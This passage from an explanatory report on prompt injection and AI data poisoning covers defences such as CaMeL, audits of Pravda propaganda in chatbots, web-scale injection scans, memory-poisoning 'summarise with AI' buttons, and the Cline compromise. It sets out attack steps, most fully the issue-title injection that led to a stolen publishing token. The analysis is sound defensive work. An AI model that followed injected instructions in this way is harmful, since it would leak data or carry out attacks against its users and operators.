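1. **Plan.** The planning model sees this request and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: find Lena's latest email, have the reading model extract the name of the report, find that file, and send it to Lena's address in the user's contacts.
2. **Read.** The reading model receives the email and returns a file name, such as "Q3 sales".
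3. **Track.** The software labels each value with its source and with the people who may see it.
4. **Check.** Before it sends anything, the software compares those labels with a policy that the developer wrote in advance. In this example, a file may go only to people who already have access to it, unless the user approves.

The labels just before sending would look like this:

| Value | Source | Who may see it |
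|---|---|---|
| Lena's address | The user's contacts | The user |
| File name | Lena's email | The user and Lena |
| File contents | Company storage, selected using a name from Lena's email | Everyone with access to the file |

Suppose an attacker has taken over Lena's account and put an instruction in the email to forward the user's login codes to an outside address. The reading model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tool for searching or sending mail. The planning model never receives the instruction, and its program contains no step that forwards the codes, so the attack fails however persuasive the wording is.

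The attacker can still influence the file name. If the reading model returns "salaries" instead of "Q3 sales", the program will fetch the salary file, because separating the plan from the data doesn't protect the data. The altered account number on an invoice exploits the same weakness. The labels provide a second defence. Lena has no access to the salary file, so the software stops and asks the user. If the attacker names another file that Lena is already allowed to read, the policy allows it, and the user sends the wrong report.

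#### What the guarantee costs

On AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee, while an undefended agent completed 84%. It also used nearly three times as many tokens in the median case, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

CaMeL works especially poorly when the next step depends on instructions in a document. If the user writes "do what Lena asks in her email", the planning model has to write the plan without reading the email, so it can't specify whether to send a file or book a room. The developer could let the model plan again after reading the email, but the email's contents would then control the plan.

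The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write for each tool. A loose policy will permit a harmful action every time. CaMeL doesn't check whether a text is true, so a malicious email can still lead to a misleading summary. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn of side channels, where an agent's behaviour reveals private data. For example, if the number of web pages a program opens depends on a private value, whoever owns the pages could learn something about that value.

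Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it controls how information flows through an agent so that software, rather than the model's judgement, stops injected instructions from taking effect.

### Closed exits and user confirmation

Developers can add narrower limits to an existing assistant without redesigning it. Google reasons that no detector catches every injection, so it uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Perplexity's block on local files in Comet works on the same principle. In the 500-round campaigns, 15,000 attacks leaked nothing when a filter checked the model's output.

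That perfect record may not carry over to an assistant with access to a mailbox. A filter can easily search for a secret the developer knows in advance, but almost any sentence in a mailbox might be private. Each rule also covers only the routes its designers thought of.

Limiting the size of an action can help when blocking it completely would make the assistant useless. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the amount a worker can pay out. If the cap is £50 and the software allows one refund per order, a successful injection costs the employer at most £50 per order.

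User confirmation is for actions that can't be allowed or blocked by a fixed rule. Gemini asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and hands some sensitive browser steps to the user. But the user has to understand the request, and an attacker may have influenced how the agent describes it. The request is harder to disguise if software, rather than the agent, fills in the actual recipient and the data to be sent. People tend to approve frequent requests without reading them, so confirmation probably works best for rare actions, such as a payment to a new account.

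OpenAI also advises people to use Atlas without logging in to websites unless the task requires a login. This keeps private data out of the agent's reach, so it helps even if an injection succeeds.

### Whether the problem can be solved

David C argues that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, because a language model only predicts the next token. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted helper that others can trick into misusing its authority. Developers should therefore try to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

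OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion about its browser agent. It considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", like scams aimed at people, and plans to find new attacks and defend against them before outsiders use them. It can see its model's private reasoning and use far more computing power than most attackers, which gives it some advantages. OpenAI sells a general-purpose agent, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this approach to one that restricts what the agent can do.

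The CaMeL paper claims a more limited guarantee, based on the system's architecture. Even if the model reading the content obeys the attacker, the software won't carry out an action that breaks the policy. The paper doesn't claim that the model will resist an injection. David C's position is compatible with this, and he cites the paper when he recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model.

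People disagree about how much useful work an agent can do in practice within such limits. A company that wants an agent to match invoices with purchase orders can specify the steps and the permitted payments, and the guarantee is probably worth a few failed tasks. A browser agent that has to compare flights, read unfamiliar pages and revise its plan is much harder to confine. The seven-point loss on AgentDojo probably understates how much usefulness that kind of agent would lose, because what it reads has to shape what it does next.

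## What attackers have done outside research

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. There is much less public evidence of attacks by other people, and this table sorts those cases by how far each one got.

| How far it got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Researchers showed it and the vendor patched it | EchoLeak, ReLeak and most of the other attacks on assistants, with no known exploitation |
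| Somebody attempted it in public | Tools for spoiling training data; most instructions hidden in web pages; notes that companies tried to plant in assistants' memories |
| It worked on a real system | Russian propaganda that chatbots found through web search; the compromise of the coding tool Cline |
| It caused harm that somebody measured | Cline again, if about 4,000 downloads of an altered program count as harm |

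### Backdoors in deployed models

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in a major deployed model. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a backdoor would be to come to light. Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that at least one major model has one, and then hears of no discovery:

- If a backdoor had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, the suspicion should fall to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80) ≈ 2%.
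- If it had a 10% chance, the suspicion should fall only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80) ≈ 18%.

The second case is probably closer to the truth. Backdoors are hard to find, and a company that found one might keep quiet about it. An attacker also has good reason to save a working backdoor for a valuable target. The better reason to doubt that such backdoors are common is that they are hard to plant. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to make a small agent run a harmful command reliably.

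### Open attempts to spoil training data

Some people poison data openly, as a protest or to protect their work. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool for artists, in January 2024. It changes an image so slightly that people barely notice, but a model trained on enough of these images learns a wrong association and, for example, draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could spoil the image generator Stable Diffusion XL's output for a prompt. They want to make training on unlicensed art expensive enough that developers pay for licences instead. No one seems to have published a measurement of damage to a commercial image generator.

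Poison Fountain, the 2026 project whose output Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran through data filters, is an attempt to sabotage AI models by getting companies' crawlers to collect bad data, according to Futurism. The organisers ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to the material, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which carries a report by The Register. The Register's anonymous source claimed that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

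The project was inspired by the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but that finding is a poor guide to what the project can achieve. Its faulty code and false statements have no trigger and must compete with correct material on the same subjects. Some of its output would probably get through the filters, but nobody seems to have measured an effect on a trained model. Because the project is public, developers can collect its output and remove matching text from their training data.

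### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The Project concluded that the network was probably publishing for AI models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming".

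The dispute over whether this works began in March 2025, when the ratings company NewsGuard published an audit titled *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

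*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found that only 21 of 416 chatbot answers (5%) supported a false claim. The researchers, working from Britain and Switzerland in April, put 13 prompts to four chatbots and repeated each prompt.

Part of the gap comes from scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caution attached, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The prompts also differed. Hostile requests made up 150 of NewsGuard's 450 prompts and could account for almost all, but not all, of the 151 answers that repeated a claim, because six of the ten chatbots also accepted the false premise of a simple question about why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network.

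The two studies agree much more closely on how often chatbots cited Pravda's websites. Chatbots did so in 56 of 450 answers (12%) in NewsGuard's audit and 34 of 416 (8%) in the later study. Only four of those 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, although about a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

#### Grooming or gaps in coverage

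Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only the propaganda. Their prompts fell into three groups, which they had sent in equal numbers per prompt:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
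| Five on obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations in all three groups. This test seems too strict. A campaign that floods the web should succeed first where it has the least competition. A data void may therefore explain where planted text gets through, but it doesn't show that nobody planted the text. The researchers reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk and doesn't appear to target gaps, but an operation that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without aiming at them. Lawfare also treats data voids and deliberate grooming as problems that can both occur.

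Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. He had invented the subject, so it was a data void, with no other pages to contradict his.

#### Live search or training

Despite Schneier's title, the hot-dog page almost certainly worked through live search, since a day is too short for a developer to collect a page, train on it and release the model. The same reasoning applies to much of NewsGuard's audit, in which one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, later found chatbots citing Russian state media, the Odessa Journal reported that OpenAI attributed part of the problem to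 search results, not to manipulation of the model.

Blocking a website from search would not remove claims a model had already learned in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for signs that propaganda had reached training data. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

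DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which goes further than its evidence. The researchers tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the start of articles and checking whether it could complete them. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its material, so the test could not show whether any model had learned from the network. The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but it could not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, a separate Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 Doppelgänger pages, but archived pages may never be used to train a model.

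Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl therefore saved empty pages for those sites.

There is better evidence that governments influence what models learn by way of ordinary state media. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language can affect training data without planting anything on foreign websites.

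#### Later audits

NewsGuard reported in *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* that chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time. This figure includes both answers that repeated a claim and answers that neither repeated nor debunked it. In March, these made up 33.55% and 18.22% of answers, or about 52% in total. The rate fell by about half, though the claims tested may have changed.

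ISD published its own results in October 2025, in Maristany de las Casas's *Talking points*. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* describes a smaller test that the German broadcaster NDR ran in 2026. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025.

| Test | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
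| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Answers that repeated a Pravda claim, with or without a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Answers that confirmed a false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | Answers that repeated a Pravda claim or did not address it | 24% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Answers that cited any source linked to the Russian state | 18% |
| Centrum.cz on NDR, 2026 | Queries for which chatbots cited Pravda | 2 of 30 |
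| NPR, August 2026 | Answers that debunked a false story | About 75% |

These numbers measure too many different things to show a trend, but the NPR test also compared chatbots with ordinary search. Chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the links below them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. The first objection fits the data-void explanation, since few people ask about obscure propaganda. But many people can start asking about a false story within hours of a bombing or an election.

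### Instructions hidden in web pages

Google searched Common Crawl's monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages for known patterns of prompt injection. Gemini and human reviewers then removed false alarms, SecurityWeek reports. The remaining cases included pranks, advice to visiting AI systems, attempts to keep them away, search-engine tricks and some malicious attacks. Most came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages told an assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer, though Google thought this simple attempt was unlikely to work.

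Detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev. They would roughly triple in a year if that rate continued, but three months is a short time to judge a trend. The search also left out social media, and it could find only wording that resembled known injections, so it would probably have missed the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak.

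trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections in a Web-Scale Corpus* gives counts from a search of 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, plus 3,346 snapshots that already matched a sign of injection. It produced 15,387 confirmed cases, or at most about one per 78,000 addresses. Just over half were in the response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that readers never see. An assistant is exposed to those only if its software passes the headers to the model.

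A model won't necessarily obey an instruction planted on a web page. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that models complied in up to 8% of cases, with the highest rates in smaller models that received pages as plain text. This rate is low, but an attacker pays almost nothing to leave text on a page that thousands of assistants may read.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, offers clearer evidence of attackers with something to gain. Unit 42 saw a page that tried to get past an AI system for reviewing advertisements, the first such case it had observed. It also catalogued 22 techniques for building injections, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, though that count doesn't measure how many attacks there were.

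There seems to be no comparable public survey of email, although many of the most serious attacks on assistants begin with an email. Researchers can download an archive of the web, but only mail providers and their customers can search private inboxes.

### Companies that plant favourable notes

Some businesses have tried memory poisoning as marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described web pages with buttons that offer to summarise an article with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

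Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, over a period that Aviatrix gives as 60 days. Since the visitor has to press the button, this is a one-click attack. It uses the same kind of pre-filled link as Reprompt, but to win customers rather than steal data.

Microsoft observed attempts and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Nobody has published a count of people whose assistants gave them worse advice as a result. Such harm would be hard to notice, because a user who asks for a good accountant expects the assistant to name one. An assistant could prevent most of it by showing the user each new memory and asking before saving it.

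### The compromise of Cline

Cline is an AI coding tool that developers install on their own computers. Its maintainers used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues that people filed on the project's public GitHub page. Between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could give that agent instructions through an issue, according to Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, a disclosure by the researcher who found the flaw. The attack went as follows:

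1. The attacker filed an issue with instructions in its title, and the agent followed them.
2. This let the attacker put altered files into a cache, a store of software components that different automated jobs could reuse.
3. The job that built Cline's nightly releases loaded those files, which gave the attacker the token for publishing Cline on npm, a public registry of software packages.
4. On 17 February, somebody used the stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer.

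In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) confirms the last step. The earlier steps are partly reconstructed. Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project and says that someone else carried out the real attack, and the AI Incident Database lists a report that calls the cache step "suspected". *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* explains that the attacker found Khan's test before Khan published his findings.

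An outsider got in through the injection, and the rest of the attack relied on conventional weaknesses. The agent had broad privileges even though it read text from strangers. Willison points out that the agent's job shared a cache with the release job, although only the release job needed the publishing token. The token for nightly builds could also publish the normal version. A project could fix any of these weaknesses without making the model better at resisting injections.

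Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, but Cline kept using the vulnerable job for another 39 days. Removing the job did not stop the attack, because the stolen token still worked eight days later.

The Hacker News reports that the altered version was available for about eight hours and did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer computers may have been affected than the headline suggests, since automated systems also download packages and one person can download the same package twice. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is independent evidence that the package reached real users. The attacker only installed OpenClaw, but could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords.
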